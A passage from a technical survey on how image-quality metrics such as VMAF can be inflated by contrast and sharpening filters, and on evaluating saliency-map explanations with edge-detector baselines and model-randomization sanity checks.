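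A VIF value above 1 is consistent with the data processing inequality. The eye's noise enters after the filter, and a stronger signal loses less information to that noise, so added contrast makes the picture more usable to the viewer. But VIF has no penalty for excessive contrast, so more contrast always raises the score.

The detail loss metric (DLM) splits the fine detail of the altered frame into surviving original detail and added damage, and uses only the surviving part. It normally caps that part at the strength of the original. But where vertical and horizontal detail have grown in nearly the same proportion, as is typical of contrast enhancement, it counts the whole increase as surviving detail.

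*Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (Zvezdakova et al., 2019) exploited this response on four videos. It used unsharp masking, which subtracts a blurred copy from a frame and adds the difference back to strengthen the edges, and histogram equalization, which spreads the brightness values over a wider range. A program searched for settings that raised VMAF without changing SSIM. On one time-lapse video, light sharpening raised VMAF from 68.2 to 72.0 while SSIM went from 0.879 to 0.878, and the two frames looked practically the same. The study did not include viewer ratings.

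### Tuned filters on 618 videos

Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues repeated the attack on a much larger scale in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021). They collected 618 high-definition videos, including professional footage, users' own recordings and computer animation. For each video, they tuned a filter on the first ten frames to maximize the VMAF score, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far.

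The most effective filter was contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalization (CLAHE), which equalizes small tiles of the frame separately and limits how much it raises the contrast in each. It increased VMAF by a median of 50.2% and an average of 63.17%. A quarter of the videos gained more than 86.8%, and the largest gain was 218.8%. In most cases where the score rose by more than 50%, the picture got worse.

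The first version of *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021) gives some of these gains in points, and the later version gives the same numbers in percent. Points and percent are nearly equivalent here because the baseline was the score of an original compared with itself, which is close to 100. A gain of 218.8% therefore means a score above 300, which is possible only without the usual cut-off at 100. With that cut-off in everyday use, the filters matter mainly for compressed videos, which start with lower scores. Siniukov and colleagues compressed several of their videos at five bitrates and found that the gains persisted and were generally larger at the higher bitrates.

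Their averages describe what determined tuning can achieve, which is more than the filters would do on a typical video. If no setting raised a video's score, they left the video unprocessed and recorded a gain of zero, so no result could be negative. They also chose the settings by their VMAF scores, much as a researcher might choose among 20 blur widths by their deletion scores. Histogram equalization is a better test of the metric because it has no settings to tune, and it still raised the score by more than 37.9% on a quarter of the videos.

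To find out whether the pictures had improved, Siniukov and colleagues showed 114 people pairs of versions of six videos, drawn from the original and five processed versions of each, and collected 1,584 answers. Viewers preferred the original to a processed version in 58.3% of direct comparisons, although processing had raised VMAF by an average of 46%. The researchers concluded that the versions were mostly indistinguishable.

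The 58.3% may hide larger differences, because it averages over filters that viewers liked and filters they disliked. Viewers least liked the combination of sharpening and gamma correction (a curve that lightens or darkens the midtones). They most liked a tone-mapping filter, which compresses the range between the darkest and brightest areas, and preferred it to the originals. The size of the VMAF gain did not predict these preferences. The combination and the tone-mapping filter raised VMAF by nearly the same amount, 35 and 37 points on average, while CLAHE raised it by 68.

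### Netflix's repair

Netflix's remedy was a second version of the metric, VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain". In the formula for VIF, it replaces $g$ with 1 wherever $g$ is larger, so the patch with 1.5 times the contrast scores exactly 1 instead of 1.15. A similar cap in DLM stops surviving detail from exceeding the original. Li tried both versions on one frame of a test clip, with the cut-off at 100 turned off:

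| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with VMAF tuning | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The last two rows come from libaom, an open-source video encoder with an optional mode that processes frames before compression to raise their VMAF. The tuned frame scores almost 10 points higher than the normal one on ordinary VMAF and almost 6 points lower on NEG. According to Siniukov and colleagues, libaom's developers had reported that this preprocessing let them reach the same VMAF with 37.91% less data, compared with 4.69% less when they optimized only the compression.

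Netflix also kept the ordinary version. Li's reason was that sharpening and added contrast can improve what viewers see when applied properly, although VMAF overrates them when they are overdone. A service measuring its whole video pipeline may want to count that benefit. Counting it can distort a comparison of encoders, because a company can build a sharpening filter into its encoder and appear to compress better. Outsiders often can't separate the sharpening from the compression in a proprietary product.

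Li also compared NEG's scores with viewers' ratings on two public sets of videos and found that they matched as well as the ordinary version's scores did. Those videos had only been compressed or rescaled, so the comparison shows that the caps don't make scores less accurate in ordinary use, but it provides little evidence of how well NEG handles enhanced videos.

Siniukov and colleagues also raised NEG by applying gamma correction and then sharpening. The score rose by up to 23.6%, by 5.93% on average, and by more than 5% on 15 of 22 compressed videos. The caps don't prevent this because they apply only above the level of the original, and compression pushes a frame below it. Suppose compression leaves the example patch with $g=0.8$ and a damage variance of 1, for a VIF of 0.84. Multiplying the contrast by 1.25 brings $g$ back to 1 and also enlarges the damage, but VIF still rises to 0.89.

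In this example the squared error also falls, from 17 to 1.6, so the patch is closer to the original. Some of the gains on NEG may therefore reflect real repairs. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* says that videos tuned for NEG look better than videos tuned for VMAF, but the study with 114 viewers tested only the videos tuned for VMAF.

All of these figures are for older models. In June 2026, the project page of Netflix's *VMAF* announced a new generation, v1.

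### Newer metrics and stronger attacks

Some newer metrics, such as LPIPS and DISTS, compare images through the activations of a trained network instead of pixel formulas. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, tested both, along with VIF and HaarPSI, which compares edges and textures with a simple wavelet filter. For each metric, they trained a small network to alter any image before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would score better. With the simulated JPEG used in training, the largest improvements were 34.5% for DISTS, 36.8% for LPIPS, 98.0% for VIF and 22.6% for HaarPSI. With real JPEG compression at a low quality setting, the average improvements were 6% for DISTS, 19% for LPIPS, 20% for VIF and 2% for HaarPSI.

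They then asked 531 people to choose between ordinary compressed images and altered ones. For all four metrics, the altered image usually had the better score, and people usually chose the other one:

| Metric | Altered image had the better score | People chose the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |

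PSNR and SSIM were the best metrics for detecting the manipulation because they generally fell when the target metric rose. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin still consider them too weakly related to people's ratings to measure visual quality. They also warn that someone could train a network to raise all the metrics at once, so that no metric would reveal the change.

Researchers can now also calculate how each pixel affects an image's VMAF score and use that gradient to raise the score. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025) altered images this way. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) instead hoped to improve three neural image codecs (networks that compress and restore images) by training them further on NEG, which had agreed best with viewers in a 2025 comparison.

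Training only the decoder, the half that restores the picture, damaged the images. In one codec, NEG rose from 79.8 to 85.1 while PSNR fell from 31.6 to 13.9 dB, which means the typical pixel error grew from about 7 brightness levels to about 52. Horizontal lines and ripples covered that codec's restored images, and the other two codecs produced checkerboard patterns.

Mixing the metrics prevented this. With 80% of the weight on squared error and 10% each on NEG and multi-scale SSIM, PSNR stayed within 0.03 dB of the result from training on squared error alone, and NEG still improved by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The mixture works because a pattern that raises NEG usually increases the squared error, which now counts against it. Fingscheidt and colleagues showed sample images but did not run a viewer study, so it is uncertain how much of the remaining gain people would notice.

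They also describe another defence, from 2025, in which Lavrushkin and colleagues trained a substitute for VMAF on images designed to fool it. This makes the metric itself harder to inflate, whereas the mixed training goal protects only the codec trained with it.

### How far the comparison with explanations goes

Scores rise in much the same way in both fields. Increasing contrast raises VMAF, and squaring attribution values raises the share that falls on a central object, because both formulas give more weight to strong values. Keeping two versions of a metric, as Netflix does with VMAF, would also be useful for explanations, since the same processing step can help a reader and still spoil a comparison between methods.

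The perception-distortion tradeoff applies less well to explanations, although it resembles the conflict between plausible and faithful ones. The proof concerns images with missing information, where a program must guess. Computing an exact gradient involves no guessing because the whole network is available, so the theorem doesn't rule out an exact map that also looks convincing.

The largest difference is that an attribution map usually has no original to compare it with. PSNR can reveal a manipulated image because it is measured against the original, which gives the correct value of every pixel. When researchers use SSIM to compare two attribution maps, both maps may be wrong. They can choose a target to use instead of an original, but they then have to justify that choice.

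Only 1.3% of people chose the images altered to raise VIF. Because VIF is supposed to predict how good an image looks to people, this vote showed that the higher scores didn't reflect better images. The same vote on two heatmaps would measure only how plausible they look, so human judgment can't settle whether an explanation has improved.

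## Edge detectors as explanations that ignore the model

A heatmap can look plausible even if no network helped produce it. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output for three photographs with attribution maps from Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output. An edge detector uses only the photograph, so the resemblance raises the question of how much the attribution maps depend on the network.

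### How a Sobel filter finds edges

The Sobel filter, a standard edge detector from 1968, estimates how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel. It lays two grids of weights, called kernels, over the 3 × 3 patch around the pixel:

$$K_x=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_y=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying each kernel by the patch, cell by cell, and adding up the nine products gives $G_x$, the change from left to right, and $G_y$, the change from top to bottom. The edge strength is $\sqrt{G_x^2+G_y^2}$. Take a patch on the border between a dark area and a bright one:

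$$\begin{pmatrix}10&10&90\\10&10&90\\10&10&90\end{pmatrix}$$

The right column contributes 90 + 180 + 90 = 360 to $G_x$ and the left column contributes −40, so $G_x$ is 320. The top and bottom rows cancel, so $G_y$ is 0 and the edge strength is 320. If all nine pixels were 90, both sums would be zero, because the weights in each kernel add up to zero. The filter therefore draws outlines and leaves areas of uniform brightness black.

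The edge detector's map $E_0$ serves as a baseline that ignores the model. It is computed from the photograph alone, so $I(M;E_0\mid X)=0$ for every model, in the earlier notation. It can still look like a good explanation, because edges often fall on the object that the classifier names. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this can lead to confirmation bias. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's, as measured by SSIM.

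### Why a convolutional network's gradient shows edges

Most image networks are convolutional, which means that they slide small filters across the picture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed the simplest case, with a single 3 × 3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a sum over all positions:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{ij}),\qquad z_{ij}=\sum_{k,l=-1}^{1}w_{kl}\,x_{i-k,\,j-l}.$$

Each pixel away from the border contributes to nine of the filter outputs $z$, once with each weight. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. Then

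$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k,l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}.$$

The photograph affects this gradient only through the pattern of active units. Inside a uniform region, all nine units have the same output, so every pixel gets the same gradient, which is the sum of the weights if the units are active and zero if they are not. Near an edge, only some of the units may be active. The gradient there is then a partial sum of the weights, which usually differs from the value in uniform regions.

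A single row of pixels can show this. Suppose the row continues unchanged on both sides, and the filter takes twice the left neighbour, adds the pixel itself and subtracts twice the right neighbour. The last line of the table reverses the sign of all three weights.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
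| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, reversed filter | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two flat stretches get the same gradient even though one is five times as bright. With either filter, the gradient differs from its flat value at the same four pixels, so the photograph determines where the edge appears in the map, while the weights determine the numbers there.

Edges don't have to appear in the gradient, as one reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues suspected. If all the weights and brightness values are positive, every unit is active and the gradient is flat across the edge. Deep networks have many filters, so some will probably switch on or off at any given edge, but Adebayo and colleagues only suggested that a similar principle might apply to stacked layers.

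### How multiplying by the input prints the image

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients put the photograph into the map more directly, because both multiply by pixel values. In a linear model with random weights, the plain gradient map is white noise, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give a noisy copy of the photograph.

The copy appears because the noise averages out to the eye. Let $u_i$ be a random gradient drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The average size of the product is

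$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_iu_i|=\sqrt{2/\pi}\;s\,|x_i|\approx 0.8\,s\,|x_i|,$$

so a pixel's brightness in the map is, on average, proportional to its value in the photograph.

Multiplying gradients by the input can make unrelated models seem to agree. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying the image by two independent sets of random gradients gives two maps whose absolute values have a correlation of about 0.58. With the signs kept, the correlation is zero. If the brightness values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they might be in a photograph, the correlation of the absolute values falls to about 0.30. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that the input dominates the gradient especially in sparse images such as digits.

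Another reviewer thought the real problem was the special role of the value 0, which always gets an attribution of 0. In pictures of digits, 0 means no pen stroke, but in a photograph black is as much a colour as grey or white. Rescaling brightness from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] makes mid-grey vanish from the map instead of black, although the photograph looks the same.

### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the input

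Guided Backpropagation never multiplies by the photograph, yet its maps can reproduce it. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a network with one layer of many random filters, followed by a ReLU and a layer that computes the class scores. Write $y$ for one small patch of the photograph, $w_i$ for a filter and $v_i$ for the weight that connects the filter's output at that patch to the class score. The patch's part of the map is proportional to

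$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]\;w_i .$$

The condition $w_i\cdot y>0$ keeps only the filters that respond positively to the patch. These filters point in many directions, but each has a positive component along $y$. Their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel on average, so their sum points along $y$ and reproduces the patch. Guided Backpropagation has discarded the negative $v_i$, so no negative terms cancel this sum. The ordinary gradient keeps them, and the positive and negative terms cancel, leaving noise.

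The patches form an approximate copy of the photograph when put back in their places. The choice of class affects only the $v_i$, and with many random filters the positive parts of the $v_i$ have nearly the same average for every class. The copy is therefore nearly the same whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

Small filters are essential, because a small patch has few directions to average over. For 3 × 3 filters on colour images, Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. When they connected every unit to the whole image instead, the picture was worse than with 64 small filters, even with 70,000 units and a reduced image.

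Training makes the recovery partial because the early filters of a trained network respond mostly to edges. Patches without edges drop out, leaving something like an outline drawing. Nie and colleagues found that in VGG-16, a deeper classifier, the trained convolutional layers did this filtering. Randomizing the weights of the final layers, which combine the evidence into class scores, hardly changed the map.

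They also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. The gradient maps differed much more between classes than the Guided Backpropagation maps did. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

### What a resemblance to edges proves

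These findings suggest that if a method does no better than an edge detector, it explains nothing about the model, because an edge detector's output contains no information about the model.

Reviewers of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues objected to the inference that an explanation method fails because its maps resemble an edge detector's output. One pointed out that networks process edges and shapes, so their maps can be expected to show them. Another noted that a network with a single convolutional layer is little more than an edge detector with pooling, so edges may be the right explanation of it. The row of eight pixels supports the reviewers. Both gradient lines show an edge in the same place, but a reader could tell from their different numbers which filter the network has.

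Suppose one network adds up the edge strengths in a photograph and another adds up the brightness. A Sobel filter produces the same edge map for both. The map is a reasonable explanation of the first network, but only by coincidence, and it is wrong for the second. An explanation method's map should therefore change when the model does, which researchers can check by randomizing the network. Guided Backpropagation partly meets this standard. Its map depends on the trained convolutional layers but barely on the layers that distinguish between classes, which matter most to someone asking why the network classified an image as a panda.

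The argument works better against scores. If a Sobel filter scores as well as an attribution method on a benchmark, the method's score is no evidence that its map contains information about the model. The map may still contain information the benchmark doesn't measure.

### When edge detectors win a benchmark

This has happened on a benchmark with known answers. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) made small images with one or two block shapes over a noisy background and trained networks to tell two classes apart by the shapes. They scored 16 attribution methods by how well the maps matched the shapes' pixels. They applied the same scoring to four baselines that ignore the model: a Sobel filter, a Laplace filter (which compares each pixel with its neighbours on all sides at once), random numbers and the image itself.

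In two of the four tasks, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method when the background was smooth. The smoothing explains much of this, because Clark and colleagues had blurred the background about seven times as widely as the shapes, so most sharp changes in brightness belonged to a shape. They also cautioned that in one of these tasks, the randomly placed and rotated shapes stood out more than objects usually do in realistic images.

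Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) ran into the same problem with a new attribution method in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. On the randomly placed shapes with smooth backgrounds, the method did much better than other attribution methods but no better than the Sobel and Laplace filters. The filters' success depended on the images, however. When the researchers used brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked clear edges, both filters failed to find the lesions in the examples shown.

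The benchmark's definition of a correct attribution also helps the filters. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with two features, $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is noise. A model can recover the signal exactly by computing $x_1-x_2$. Its gradient is (1, −1), which correctly shows that the model uses both features. But $x_2$ by itself contains no information about the signal, so the benchmark counts any attribution to it as an error. Such features are called suppressor variables, and smooth backgrounds contain many of them.

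Clark and colleagues chose this definition because people often expect an explanation to highlight features that are related to the answer. But under this definition, a faithful map can score lower than an edge detector because it shows what the network uses. The Laplace filter's success therefore doesn't prove that the methods it beat misdescribed their networks.

### Blobs, random maps and other baselines

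The simplest baseline for localization scores is a random map. On average, the share of its attribution that falls on the object equals the share of the image that the object covers. Nishankar and colleagues report this baseline as 0.18 for exact object outlines, so the Grad-CAM shares of 0.51 to 0.60 in their benchmark are well above it.

Pointing at the centre of the image is a stricter baseline, because objects are often there. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the pointing game, included it. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, pointing at the centre scored a hit 69.5% of the time. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, reached 68.1% on one of the networks. The best method reached 85.1%.

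The study also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the object covered less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object was present. The centre baseline's score fell to 42.6% and the best method's to 72.3%, widening the gap between them from about 16 points to 30.

For tests that score the whole map, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) used a round blob in the middle of the image. The blob's width makes no difference, because the scores depend only on the order of the pixels. The study compared it with class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, on three collections, with CAM's scores averaged over three networks:

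| Images | Centred blob | CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.9 | 62.4 |
| CUB (birds) | 55.9 | 70.8 |
| OpenImages | 46.7 | 60.5 |

The blob gets more than three quarters of CAM's score on each collection. On OpenImages, Guided Backpropagation averaged over noisy inputs, as in SmoothGrad, scored 44.9, lower than the blob's score. The method is therefore poor at finding objects on this test, but its maps may still contain information about the network, since a network may rely on a small part of an object.

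Each baseline can expose a different weakness in a score:

| Baseline | What it uses | What a high score for it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Chance | The target region covers much of the image |
| Centred blob | Position | Targets tend to be in the middle |
| The image itself | Pixel values | Targets differ in brightness from the background |
| Edge detector | Local contrast | Targets have sharper edges than the background |

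The same idea applies beyond localization. Researchers have used a Sobel map as a control in ROAR. For explanations of language models, the corresponding baseline uses only the text.

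## Randomizing the model, and how noise passes the test

An edge detector draws the same map of a photograph regardless of which network a researcher wants to explain. Adebayo and colleagues built a test on this observation. They randomized a trained network to destroy what it had learned, applied an explanation method to the same image again, and compared the new map with the old one. If the two maps are nearly the same, the method cannot be showing what the network learned.

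### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts with a trained network and its map for one image. The researcher replaces the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers and computes the map again. Then the next layer down gets random weights too, and so on until the whole network is random. This process, called cascading randomization, took 17 steps for Inception v3. A variant randomizes a single layer and keeps the others intact to measure how much the map depends on that layer.

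The label test checks whether a map depends on the relationship between images and their labels. The researcher shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 may be labeled an 8, and trains a new network of the same design on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until it gave more than 95% of the training images their shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorizing them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

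Besides Inception v3 on ImageNet, they tested two small networks, one convolutional and one not, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). They measured similarity by rank correlation, once with the signs of the attributions and once with absolute values. For ImageNet they added SSIM and a comparison of edge directions called HOG (histogram of oriented gradients). As a baseline for unrelated maps, they compared real maps of 50 images with random ones, and every average was within 0.005 of zero.

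The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Neither method's map changed in the weight test, no matter how much of the network was randomized. For one network, which estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation map changed visibly, but it still gave positive attributions to most of the digit.

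Deciding which methods passed took some judgement. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed in the same high range as Guided Backpropagation's, yet Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as sensitive to the weights.

### Integrated Gradients fails without signs and passes with them

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps of the trained and randomized networks had a high rank correlation, and a bird in one photograph remained recognizable after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. The correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the signs were kept.

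In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent Integrated Gradients, traced the apparent failure to the way the test compared the maps. They repeated the comparison on 50 MNIST digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in such an image are black, and with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives them an attribution of exactly 0 for any network. After taking absolute values, these pixels share the lowest rank in both maps, so the rank correlation mostly reflects where the digit is.

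The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the other values are positive and unrelated. In a large image, the rank correlation is then

$$\rho=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}.$$

With half the pixels black, two unrelated maps have a correlation of 0.86. With 80% black, it is 0.98.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The remaining correlation came from multiplying by the input, since multiplying the digits by random numbers instead of gradients gave a correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the real maps dropped to 0.0, even with the black pixels included.

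They also noticed a change that rescaled pictures hide: the sum of the attributions approached zero as the network became random.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed Integrated Gradients for an Inception network on a photograph, with and without the final multiplication by the input. Without it, the SSIM between the original and randomized maps was almost half as large, and the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade onward.

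Both sides of this dispute were right about the map they tested. Randomizing the network's weights changes the signed map but leaves the absolute-value map, which many papers print, looking much the same. Taking absolute values is a cosmetic step, and here it removed most of the evidence that the map depended on the network.

### How noise gets a good score

In the weight test, low similarity counts as success. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that noise also lowers similarity. SSIM's contrast and structure terms combine into a single factor. For maps $A$ and $B$ from the trained and the randomized network, it is

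$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance. The usual value of $C_2$ is 0.0009 for maps with a range of 1. Suppose each map has a variance of 0.04 and their covariance is 0.032. Now add independent noise with a variance of 0.12 to each map. The variances rise to 0.16, but the covariance stays the same because the noise in one map is unrelated to everything in the other.

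| Maps | Variance of each | Covariance | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.80 |
| With added noise | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.20 |
| Noise alone | 0.16 | 0 | 0.003 |

The method in the second row appears far more sensitive to the model than the one in the first, although they differ only in the added noise. Rescaling the noisy maps to their old range barely helps, because it shrinks the variances and the covariance by the same factor. Adding noise is a cosmetic transformation, so the noisy maps contain no more information about either network than the clean ones. The maps in the last row contain no information about any network, yet they get a nearly perfect score.

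Binder and colleagues proved the general result that, among pairs of maps with zero or positive covariance, the expected SSIM factor is lowest when the covariance is zero, where it is at most $C_2/(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2)$. They proved similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between normalized maps, so switching to either measure does not solve the problem. Unrelated maps with a mean of zero have a squared difference of 2. In their experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to that value.

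This matters even if nobody adds noise on purpose, because in deep ReLU networks the gradient varies so erratically that its statistics resemble those of noise. The gradient may therefore do well on the test partly because it responds to the weights and partly because it is noise-like, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

Comparing two maps of the same trained network can also separate them, provided the noise varies randomly from run to run. In the example, two such noisy maps have a covariance of 0.04, which gives a similarity of 0.25. The randomized network's value of 0.20 is therefore only a little below the value for an unchanged network. For the clean maps, the two values are 1.00 and 0.80, so randomizing the network lowered the similarity by a fifth in both cases. This control does not work directly for gradients, because the same network and image always give the same gradient.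 The researcher would have to change the image slightly each time.

### Why a faithful map should keep some resemblance

Binder and colleagues' second objection is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged, and these still determine much of what the network can respond to. Write the network as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ the upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, then neither does $f$, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful map gives that pixel an attribution near zero both before and after $g$ is randomized, so the two maps must partly agree. When Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomized the others, smooth areas such as a lake or grass remained unimportant in the maps.

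Strong signals also tend to survive randomization. Suppose the next layer has random weights, and one group of units sends it signals at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size does. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it is at most about 3%. If there are five times as many weak units as strong ones, the chance is at most 7%. So the parts of the image that produced the strong signals usually still dominate the output.

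Some architectures preserve even more. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores of its 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. The map hardly changed either, because most of it came through the skip connection. A faithful map should hardly change when the network's behaviour hardly changes, so a method could make the maps less similar here only by being less faithful, for instance by adding noise.

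This objection is strong against comparisons made after only a few layers are randomized. It is a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose map of the bone X-ray persisted even after every layer was randomized. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, but they object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change.

### The conflict with occlusion tests

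Binder and colleagues had started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. One was an occlusion test, which is a deletion test that covers whole regions instead of single pixels. They ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, replacing the 30 highest-ranked regions one after another with patches from a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The order was reversed in the weight test.

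Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, found a similar advantage for Guided Backpropagation on VGG-16. Selectivity and pixel flipping both measure how the output changes as parts of the image disappear:

| Method | Selectivity (lower is better) | Pixel flipping (higher is better) | Localization (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.28 | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.84 | 1.85 | 0.55 |
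| Random map | 3.57 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

The comparison somewhat favours Guided Backpropagation, because Zimmermann and Loho tried it at several layers and reported the best ones. More seriously, the random map beat Integrated Gradients on selectivity, so a good selectivity score is weak evidence that a map describes the network.

Binder and colleagues' occlusion result may have a similar weakness. Blurring changes a patch most where it contains sharp edges, and Guided Backpropagation highlights edges. A Sobel filter might therefore have done well too, but the comparison did not include one. Guided Backpropagation can find regions that matter to most classifiers and still reveal little about the particular classifier being explained. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that occlusion tests are imperfect, since a partly covered photograph is unlike the images used to train the network.

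### The task can decide the result

In an ordinary MNIST image, the digit is the only object. A good map for a trained network outlines the digit, and the map for a random network may do the same because there is nothing else to outline. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) describes this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the comparison, so similar maps may reflect the task instead of the method.

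They designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a random network does. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and a second to identify the digit. For photographs, they put two small pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to identify only the one from a chosen group of five classes.

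Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. For the pairs of photographs, both methods highlighted only the relevant picture when the network was trained, but highlighted both pictures when it was random. Yona and Greenfeld supported this with example maps but no similarity scores, so it is unclear how consistent the effect is. They concluded that the basic requirement is sound but may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

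These results are compatible with the earlier failures because a network trained on the pairs can learn to filter out the irrelevant picture in its convolutional layers, the part of the network that Guided Backpropagation does respond to.

Text gives different results again. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to recognize positive and negative film reviews and then randomized it from the top. The median similarity between the original and randomized maps was close to zero, whether or not Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input. A language model receives each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the attributions over that list to get one value per word. Positive and negative values tend to cancel in the sum, which tends to erase any pattern from the input. Image attributions aren't summed this way, so the input's pattern stays visible.

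### Averaging the noise out, or measuring disorder

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test) averages each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, and compares the averages. It also randomizes the network from the bottom up, so that no trained lower layers can pass information to random upper ones.

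Averaging made the gradient-based methods look worse, as the noise theorem predicts. It strongly raised their SSIM after randomization but barely changed the values for Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Smooth MPRT also needs 50 times as many maps, and it does little for methods such as SmoothGrad that already average. Hedström and colleagues add that noise is arguably part of what a user gets, so removing it before the test may make a method's score unfairly high or low.

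Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how disordered each map's values are and calculates the relative increase after complete randomization:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

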